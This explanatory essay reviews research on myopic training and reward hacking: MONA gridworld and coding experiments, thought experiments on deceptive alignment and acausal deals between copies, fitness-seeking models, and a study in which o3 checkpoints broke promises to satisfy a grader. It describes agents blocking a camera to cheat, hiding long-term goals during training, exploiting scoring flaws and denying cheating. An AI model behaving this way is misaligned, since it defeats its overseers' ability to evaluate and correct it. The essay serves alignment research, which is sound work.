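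The gridworld experiment allowed longer plans. An agent moves on a 4 × 4 board with two boxes and a hole, and earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole, minus 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, so the agent is meant to score only once. But the agent can push one box in front of the camera to block its view, then push both into the hole. The honest solution earns about 0.90 if it takes 10 steps, and the cheat earns about 1.75 if it takes 25.

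Farquhar and colleagues calculated the approval from an agent that solved the task as intended, and varied how many steps ahead the training optimized, from 1 to the full 50. At one step, which is MONA, the agent pushed in a single box. As the horizon grew, it blocked the camera more often. The researchers then added random noise to the approval to imitate a poor overseer. With more noise, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even at high noise they found a horizon at which it performed well without cheating. With no approval, the agent also needed a longer horizon to learn the task, though it cheated less than with very noisy approval.

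They repeated the comparison with a small neural network. Two of three networks learned to cheat under ordinary training, and the one they reported did the intended task 7.7% of the time, compared with 99.9% with MONA. In a later test, they started with an agent that already cheated, and training it with MONA stopped the cheating. This makes it less likely that MONA works only because its agents never try the cheat.

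Heath has since replaced the perfect approval in this gridworld with a learned one. Two simple classifiers estimate how likely a step is to lead to intended behaviour and to cheating, and the difference between the two estimates is the reward. The best agent trained this way never cheated but rarely completed the task. It trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath ran most settings only once. Longer training might produce a competent agent or bring back the cheating, so the result is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe.

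### Does the approval have to know better?

*David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan's interview with one of MONA's designers, shows how much the coding result depends on the rater. If the rater gave trivial tests the same score as good ones, MONA would neither encourage nor discourage the trivial ones. Lindner thinks the rater scored thorough tests slightly higher, although its instructions mentioned only validity and correctness. The team never ran a version that rewarded correctness alone. MONA therefore doesn't need an overseer who can detect the cheat, but it helps if the overseer marks down the first step of the cheat slightly.

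Filan also put Ngo's objection to Lindner, which is that problems arise when an overseer can tell that an action's result will look good but not why it's bad. An overseer who doesn't see that the action will lead to a high reward won't approve of it for that reason, and one who also sees that the reward comes from cheating will disapprove. Lindner accepted that an agent could manipulate an overseer with such partial understanding into high approval, but thought training was unlikely to lead it there, because each small step towards the manipulation would have to look good on its own. He also thought overseers would rarely understand only this much, though he agreed that a prediction market could.

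How far the equivalence returns depends on where the approval comes from. Farquhar and colleagues arrange the options roughly from safest to least safe:

- the overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves;
- the overseer predicts how useful the step will be if the agent continues;
- a stronger predictor, such as a market, makes that prediction;
- the overseer finishes the task in a simulator and uses the result;
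- the agent finishes it in a simulator;
- the agent finishes it in the real world, and the overseer calculates the approval from what happened.

The last option amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning. The paper's coding experiment used the second option. A hydrologist who estimates by hand how useful a piece of advice will be is near the top of the list. One who consults a detailed simulation of the authority's decisions is near the bottom, although both give their score on the same afternoon.

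### What it costs in capability

An agent trained with MONA can miss good strategies whose benefits the overseer can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues say that AlphaGo's Move 37, which first looked like a blunder in its second game against Lee Sedol, would be difficult or impossible to learn this way. Filan, who follows computer Go, thought the example overstated the performance loss, because the commentators found the move strange but could see some sense in it. He suggested training a Go program with approval based on a strong amateur's evaluations and measuring how far it surpasses the amateur. Lindner liked the idea and expected such methods to reach well beyond human level, since people can recognize a good research proposal that they could never have written. He also said that the project had not produced a realistic demonstration, so it is unknown how much performance is lost.

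The method has other limits, which its designers acknowledge. It doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the coding experiment, the model sometimes wrote a program that just listed the right answer for each test, and the length penalty was partly meant to discourage this. A shorter horizon also doesn't always make an agent less capable or safer. In one small example from the paper, an agent that looks one step ahead happens to take the best path and earns 91, while one that looks two steps ahead takes another path and earns −91. By similar luck, a short-sighted agent could carry out a cheat that takes many steps.

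In early 2025 the designers advised against using MONA on current systems, because serious cheating was still rare and developers could fix it as it appeared. That advice is now out of date. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes modern agents that often cheat, exploit the tests that check their work and reason explicitly about fooling the grader. This strengthens the case for using MONA despite some loss of capability, although MONA does not prevent single-step cheats, such as hard-coding the answers to tests, which the report also lists.

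Much of Ngo's complaint about cost doesn't apply to a forecast about 2060. He conceded that nobody can wait decades to reward an action, so training for such tasks has to rely on predictions either way. A forecaster scored against a hydrologist's judgment still inherits the hydrologist's blind spots. One trained on old questions with known answers can avoid them, because it learns from real results without being rewarded for bringing them about. A planning agent can't be trained this way, because it needs to learn from the results of its own actions.

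### Can a short-sighted solver handle a far-sighted problem?

A later forum exchange between Hubinger and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, continued the dispute in more general terms. Hubinger had proposed building powerful but myopic systems, for example by having them imitate HCH. One commenter took Yudkowsky to believe in something like a conservation law, under which a plan can bring about chosen, far-reaching consequences only if something reasoned about those consequences. Another commenter divided Yudkowsky's view into two claims, that making the world safe from dangerous AI is a far-sighted problem and that a myopic solver can't solve hard far-sighted problems. Hubinger accepted the first claim and rejected the second.

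When asked how a myopic system could reason about such problems, Hubinger answered that it would use deduction, prediction and search like any other system. He said it would still be myopic in the only sense he cared about, which was being non-deceptive. The commenter arguing Yudkowsky's side replied that imitation only moves the far-sighted part into HCH, and that a model that copies HCH closely enough to get its useful planning will also copy any deception. Hubinger answered that the solution was to choose something to copy that would not deceive. He considered HCH probably safe but not capable enough, and wanted to move on to stronger goals that are still about the output, such as finding the hypothesis that best combines HCH's prior judgement with the evidence.

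Yudkowsky's own objection was more practical. He expected that accurate copies of a trustworthy person would arrive many years too late, and that imperfect copies doing vast amounts of work would be lethal. Hubinger agreed that this was a fair reply to anyone who trains a model until it seems to behave like the person and then runs it at scale. But he was hoping for a model that really had imitation as its goal, and said he was describing that target and had yet to address how to train such a model. This leaves the practical objection largely unanswered, because Yudkowsky was asking about the systems that training will produce.

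The commenters' argument is weaker against the reservoir forecaster than against an agent that acts. The forecaster reasons about distant events, but an answer of 0.30 can be correct even if nobody chose it for its effects. If the authority instead asks which plan would keep the reservoir full until 2060, a good answer is a plan selected for its consequences decades away, even if a hydrologist scores it the same day.

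## Would a myopic forecaster have no reason to deceive?

The safety case for myopia rests on an argument about deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well in training so that it can keep a different goal and pursue it later. This requires giving up something now to get more later, which a myopic system never does, so it has no reason to deceive.

A deceptive forecaster keeps its score high so that the trainers won't alter it, but it gives up utility now to get more later. In *Open Problems with Myopia* (2021), Mark Xu and Evan Hubinger use "reward" for what training gives a system (here, the score) and "utility" for what the system itself tries to maximize. Suppose a forecaster's utility is the number of pipelines that water authorities order. Answering 0.60 would get one ordered today, but the trainers would notice the exaggeration and retrain it. If it answers 0.30 until they stop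 checking, it gets none now and ten later. A myopic forecaster with the same goal would exaggerate immediately and reveal that goal to the trainers.

The first premise, that deception sacrifices something now, holds only for deception whose benefit comes later. If a hydrologist reads the forecaster's reasoning before scoring it, the forecaster can get a higher score now by making a weak case look strong. Episodic and per-step myopia both allow this, but consequence-blindness rules it out because the hydrologist's reaction is a consequence of the answer.

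The second premise, that a myopic system never makes the trade, is about what the system cares about, so training with a discount factor of 0 can't establish it. Per-step myopia fully supports the premise, but episodic myopia rules out only trades between episodes, so a system could still deceive for a gain later in a long episode. A system with a goal over its outputs doesn't care about later results, and a consequence-blind system doesn't choose its answers for their results. Cognitive myopia would prevent a system from planning any deception, but the reservoir forecaster can't be myopic in this sense.

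### The button

Xu and Hubinger test the argument with a button that gives an agent +1 reward in the current episode and −10 in the next. Not pressing it represents deception, because the agent gives up a point now to avoid a larger loss later. They aim to build agents that reliably press the button.

Suppose the agents want reward. A far-sighted agent refrains from pressing, because pressing yields 1 − 10 = −9 and refraining yields 0. An agent that cares only about the current episode presses, because it counts only the gain of 1. The argument holds so far, but Xu and Hubinger describe several ways a myopic agent might refrain anyway.

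One is a deal between copies of the agent in successive episodes, in which each copy refrains if and only if the previous copy did. Each copy's reward depends on its own choice and the previous copy's.

| Previous agent | Reward for pressing now | Reward for refraining now |
|---|---|---|
| Pressed | −9 | −10 |
| Refrained | 1 | 0 |

Pressing earns the agent one more point in either row, and the agent can't change what its predecessor did. But if the copies reason alike, they will probably make the same choice. The likely scores are then −9 if both press and 0 if both refrain, so the deal gains each agent 9 points within its own episode. The agents don't need to communicate, since each can work out what the others will conclude.

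The copies don't have to match perfectly for refraining to be the better choice. If p is the probability that the previous agent made the same choice, an agent that treats its own choice as evidence expects 1 − 10p from pressing and −10(1 − p) from refraining, so it does better by refraining once p exceeds 0.55. An agent that counts only what its choice causes presses whatever the value of p.

A commenter on the post argues that policy-gradient training teaches reward-seeking agents to reject such deals if the training includes similar situations. Krueger's experiments fit this argument, since REINFORCE produced almost no cooperation between successive steps, while population-based training often produced it.

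Cooperation might also begin after training, as Alex Mallen discusses in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (January 2026). Suppose that several of a model's actions together seize control of its reward system. When choosing the last action, the model could then reward the earlier ones for helping. A purely causal agent would have no reason to, because it already has their help, but rewarding them would require almost no sacrifice, so even slight regard for the earlier actions might be enough. At each action, the model would also prefer to leave the risk of getting caught to the others, which creates a free-rider problem. Mallen doesn't find these obstacles very reassuring.

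### Not knowing which step it is

In another version of the button, pressing gives −10 to every agent after step 1,000. An agent that knows it is at step 5 presses, but one that doesn't know its position has to account for the probability q that it is past step 1,000. Its expected reward for pressing is 1 − 10q, so it refrains once q is above 10%, even though it still maximizes only its own step's reward.

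A forecaster that learns from old questions has good reason for such doubts, because its trainers hide the later news. Suppose it sees nothing dated after December 2026, so it can't tell whether it is answering a live question or is in a 2029 training run that replays one. It has found a flaw in the scoring program that would earn it 1 extra point, but by 2029 the trainers check for this and deduct 10 points. If the forecaster puts the chance of a replay at 5%, it expects to gain about half a point and uses the flaw, which gives the 2026 trainers a chance to discover it. At 20%, it expects to lose about a point, so it leaves the flaw alone and looks like a forecaster that would never cheat.

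This forecaster avoids a penalty that might apply to its current answer and gives up nothing for a later reward, so it can hide what it would do without violating the second premise. The commenter who expected training to discourage deals was less confident that it would discourage this kind of reasoning, because the selection pressure against it could be weak or absent.

In Xu and Hubinger's third case, an agent chooses between two buttons. One ends the environment and gives the agent +1. The other gives the agent -1 and the previous episode's agent +10. The agent may have reason to press the second button, even though the first seems better for an agent that already exists. It may be a simulation that its predecessor is running to decide whether to let it exist, in which case deferring to the predecessor improves its chances of existing. A deployed model that reasoned this way might serve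 the goals of earlier versions of itself.

They suggest looking for a "dumb decision theory", under which an agent would always defect against its copies, break any such deal, be certain about who it is and never turn itself into another kind of agent. Causal decision theory meets some of these conditions but not the last, because a causal agent can often do better by becoming an agent that keeps deals. One reader objected that this certainty isn't enough, since an agent can be certain that it is in a simulation. The reader thought that an agent would need quite specific beliefs about its origins, and that developers can't yet shape beliefs that precisely.

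### A myopic goal for any behaviour

Xu and Hubinger also point out that any sequence of actions fits some myopic goal. Suppose a forecaster answers a thousand questions honestly and then exaggerates. All of its behavior fits a goal that gives 1 point for each answer it gave, including the exaggerated ones, and 0 for any other. This goal is myopic because the forecaster never gives up points at one step to gain them at another. Demski's conversion of goals over the world into goals over outputs has a similar effect. We therefore can't conclude that a forecaster is honest just from knowing that it is myopic.

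A less artificial example is a model whose goal at each step is to do well by the standards of its training algorithm. It would be myopic and perform well in training, but it could still be unsafe. Xu and Hubinger doubt that this will matter much in practice, because such a goal is more complicated than most goals that trainers reward, and they see no series of small improvements that would lead to it. Their argument seems reasonable for a forecaster that has no information about its training, but it is less convincing for current language models, which already have a great deal.

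### How short-term scores could produce long-term goals

The agents discussed so far have myopic goals, but Carlsmith describes two ways that training on short-term scores might produce a model whose goals extend beyond the episode.

A goal may have no time limit unless something in training adds one. When a model's five minutes to solve a mathematics problem run out, it may still have the goal that someone solve it. A model rewarded for gold coins in each episode may develop the goal of getting coins for all time, which earns just as much reward if training never makes the model choose between coins now and coins later. Training on separate forecasting questions likewise doesn't distinguish between the goal of low error on the current question and the goal of low error on every question the model will ever answer, because both produce the same behavior when no answer affects another question.

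Carlsmith adds that a model may not measure time as its trainers do. It might learn to finish within a budget of tokens or simulated steps, which doesn't correspond to any fixed number of days. He thinks this makes goals that outlast the episode somewhat more likely. A model might also start with a jumble of habits and impulses and settle on a long-term goal when it reflects on what it really wants, as some people do after studying ethics. But many reflective people choose short-term goals.

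The main counterargument is that training never directly rewards a long-term goal, and penalizes one whenever it lowers the model's immediate reward. Carlsmith imagines a model that has five minutes to solve a problem and spends them writing a letter urging the world to solve it within the next century. That model would score badly. Trainers can also offer a choice between coins now and more coins later, then train against choosing the later coins. This works best before the model has situational awareness, meaning it understands that it is a model in training. After that, a model with a long-term goal may turn down the later coins to hide the goal.

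In the second way, training makes the goal itself longer-term. Suppose a model has a short-term goal that earns mediocre scores. If it had a long-term goal instead, it would see a reason to do well in training, and its scores would improve. But gradient descent makes tiny changes and keeps those that immediately raise the score. Carlsmith compares this to trying to change a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family. It is hard to imagine a tiny change to his brain that would make him devoted to the distant future. Carlsmith doesn't rule out that training could change a model's goal this way, because intuitions about what small steps can achieve have been wrong before, for example about the evolution of the eye.

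Carlsmith supports both possibilities with thought experiments and analogies. These arguments give reasons to look for long-term goals in trained models, but they don't measure how often such goals arise.

### Does thinking about 2060 make this likelier?

Carlsmith comes closest to this question when he discusses models trained on long tasks. He suspects these models are more likely to develop goals that outlast the episode, because they get used to reasoning about distant consequences and learn to predict them well. If a deceptive model needs a whole set of such habits, and not just a new goal, this training would already have taught it some of them. He has the same concern about short episodes in which a supervisor rewards whatever seems likely to produce good long-term results. He calls parts of this speculative, and one part a "very hazy" intuition.

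The reservoir forecaster gets much of this practice by predicting rainfall, demand and policy for decades ahead. But if its trainers use old questions or a judge who ignores the effects of the answer, its score doesn't depend on causing any of those things. Carlsmith's planner learns to predict the future and also earns reward for seeming to steer it. Long-range subject matter should therefore add less risk for a forecaster than for a planner. However, a forecaster that acquired a long-term goal for some other reason would already have the knowledge to pursue it.

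Carlsmith argues that even far-sighted plans don't require a far-sighted goal. In his example, someone who wants to make a billion dollars, legally and ethically, by the end of next year consults an AI that cares only about their approval of the next step it suggests. If the person can recognize good steps that they couldn't have thought of, the AI does best by suggesting good steps. If the AI can persuade them that bad steps are good, they get plans that look good and fail, which is a different problem from plans to seize power. Carlsmith agrees with critics that someone could fairly easily turn such a system into a dangerous long-term optimizer.

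There seems to be no published experiment that trains otherwise identical forecasters on near and distant questions and compares the goals they acquire.

### Models that want to score well

In 2026, researchers paid more attention to reward-seekers, which are models that aim at a high score itself and not at what their developers wanted the score to measure. Mallen's *Fitness-Seekers* places them in a broader family of models that want to do well in whatever process selects them, and distinguishes three types by what they want:

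- a reward-on-the-episode seeker wants a high score in the current episode;
- a return-on-the-action seeker wants the total reward that training credits to its current action;
- an influence-seeker wants to be the system that the developers end up using.

The first type has episodic myopia, and the second has per-step myopia if γ is 0. An influence-seeker looks further ahead, though usually to deployment and not decades, and would give up reward to reach deployment.

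Mallen suggests an "honest test" to distinguish reward-on-the-episode seekers from influence-seekers. Developers truthfully offer a model full control over its own reward inside an isolated computer system. A reward-on-the-episode seeker should set its reward to the maximum, even if that means it will never be deployed. An influence-seeker should decline and keep hiding its aims. However, a model may not believe the offer, and developers who train against the models that accept it may end up with influence-seekers.

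Mallen also gives a reason to expect such goals instead of full scheming. A schemer has to reason that a good score serves some further goal, and this extra step may disappear because training never requires it. But he thinks the short-term goals could be unstable too. If a model has a strong short-term goal and a slight long-term one, the long-term goal may prevail when the model reflects, because wanting immediate reward gives the model little reason to preserve that desire.

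A related post from March 2026, *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward*, gives rough probabilities for reward-seekers in the near future. It assigns 55% to models that seek reward only in the current episode, 25% to models that seek it beyond the episode and hide this during training, and 20% to models that do so without hiding it. The post also considers that a model may identify with all its copies, just as people use one name for all of them.

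The figures are personal judgements. The direct evidence in the post, which it describes as limited, is a single transcript from a model that researchers had built to cheat for reward. When asked to help write a detector for such cheating, the model reasoned about how to weaken it, although nobody would use the detector in that episode.

It also predicts that training will discourage goals that extend beyond the episode when episodes affect one another. For example, trainers may ask a model in a separate episode to confess to cheating. A model that wants later reward might deny it to keep the loophole open, and would lose points for the denial. Training on isolated forecasting questions keeps the forecaster's incentives short-term, but it never creates this conflict and so removes one chance to correct a long-term goal.

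### Forecasts that nobody will check in time

Even a model that reliably seeks only short-term reward poses a problem for forecasting. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (May 2026) predicts that many such models won't care what happens years from now, which makes them less likely to sabotage future systems. But it also predicts that they will do good work only where someone might check it.

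*Recursive forecasting* (Arun, April 2026) illustrates this with an imaginary model called Requiem. In August 2032, its forecasts for the next month are better than those of the best human forecasters. Its forecast for the November election has even more polished reasoning but turns out to be poor. During training, a reward model had graded all its longer-range forecasts immediately, so Requiem learned to make them impressive. It has no reason to be accurate about November, let alone 2060, but it isn't waiting for a chance to betray anyone.

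Arun's remedy is a chain of short forecasts, scored much as in Sutton's temporal-difference learning. In August the model predicts its September forecast, in September it predicts its October forecast, and in October it predicts who will win. The chain is mainly meant to give a capable model a reason to use its ability. If the October forecast has to match the result, the September forecast should be aimed at the result too, and so should the August one.

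A chain of forecasts to 2060 would be fragile. Arun notes that a known bias can build up from link to link, and does so linearly under the Brier score. If the reservoir forecaster had a bias that added 0.01 at each of 34 yearly links, an honest 0.30 probability of drought in 2060 would become 0.64 in the 2026 forecast. Training can reduce the bias, since the trainers can see the error at each link. The trainers also have to keep control of the scoring until 2060. If the model expects other AI systems to take over before then, it may shape its last forecasts to suit those systems, and the earlier forecasts will shift to match.

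That possibility raises the title question of Mallen's February 2026 post, *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?* A later post, *Secret loyalties likely raise remote influenceability*, uses "remote-influenceability" for a model's tendency to respond to a distant party that can credibly offer it more reward. It argues that a model with this tendency must care about reward beyond the current episode, since otherwise a future reward couldn't influence it. By that reasoning, the prospect of a reward from someone in 2060 couldn't influence a forecaster that cares only about today's score.

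The exception is a forecaster that is unsure whether it is in a simulation. *Fitness-Seekers* mentions a speculative case in which a short-sighted model believes a future AI is simulating it and will reward it immediately for helping with a takeover. The reward would be part of the current episode, as the penalty was in the second version of the button. Arun thinks training may remove some of this reasoning when it lowers the model's reward, but may not remove all of it.

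### What the experiments show

The best measurements of reward-seeking so far come from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI. A model that seeks a good score usually behaves like one that seeks what its developers want. To tell the two apart, the researchers changed a model's beliefs about what its grader (the automated process that scores its work) would reward.

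The researchers fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented articles, papers and textbooks. One copy was taught that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other was taught the reverse. They used training instead of a prompt because a model might distrust a claim in its prompt or recognize it as a test. In the main honesty test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without the tool.

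The models were checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run for OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The table gives the share of cases in which each one broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

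The late checkpoint was therefore honest mainly when it expected honesty to score well. On tests of coding style, it also sided increasingly with the grader over the run, while its preferences between other authorities changed comparatively little. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat for reward. This version shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

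This is good evidence that training can make a model pursue its score against its developers' wishes, but it doesn't show how far ahead the model looks. A model might follow the grader because it wants a good score for its own sake, or because it wants to avoid modification and act on another goal later. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* says that all its results fit both explanations, though the first is probably more likely for current models. To tell them apart, it suggests changing what a model believes about the grader's power over its long-term goals.

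A version of this test for the reservoir forecaster could have its forecasts scored by a hydrologist who is known to overestimate droughts. One copy of the forecaster would be told that its scores only go into a log that nobody uses again, and the other that low scores will lead the authority to replace it. If the second copy exaggerated the risk of drought more, that would suggest that it optimizes for something beyond the immediate score.

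A model's own reasoning could provide more direct evidence about its time horizon. If a model, without prompting, considered how its answers in training would shape its later versions and chose its answers accordingly, it would not be myopic by the episodic definition, however short its episodes were. Training on single forecasts does little to encourage this habit, but forecasters such as Turtel and colleagues' start out as general language models and could already have it.
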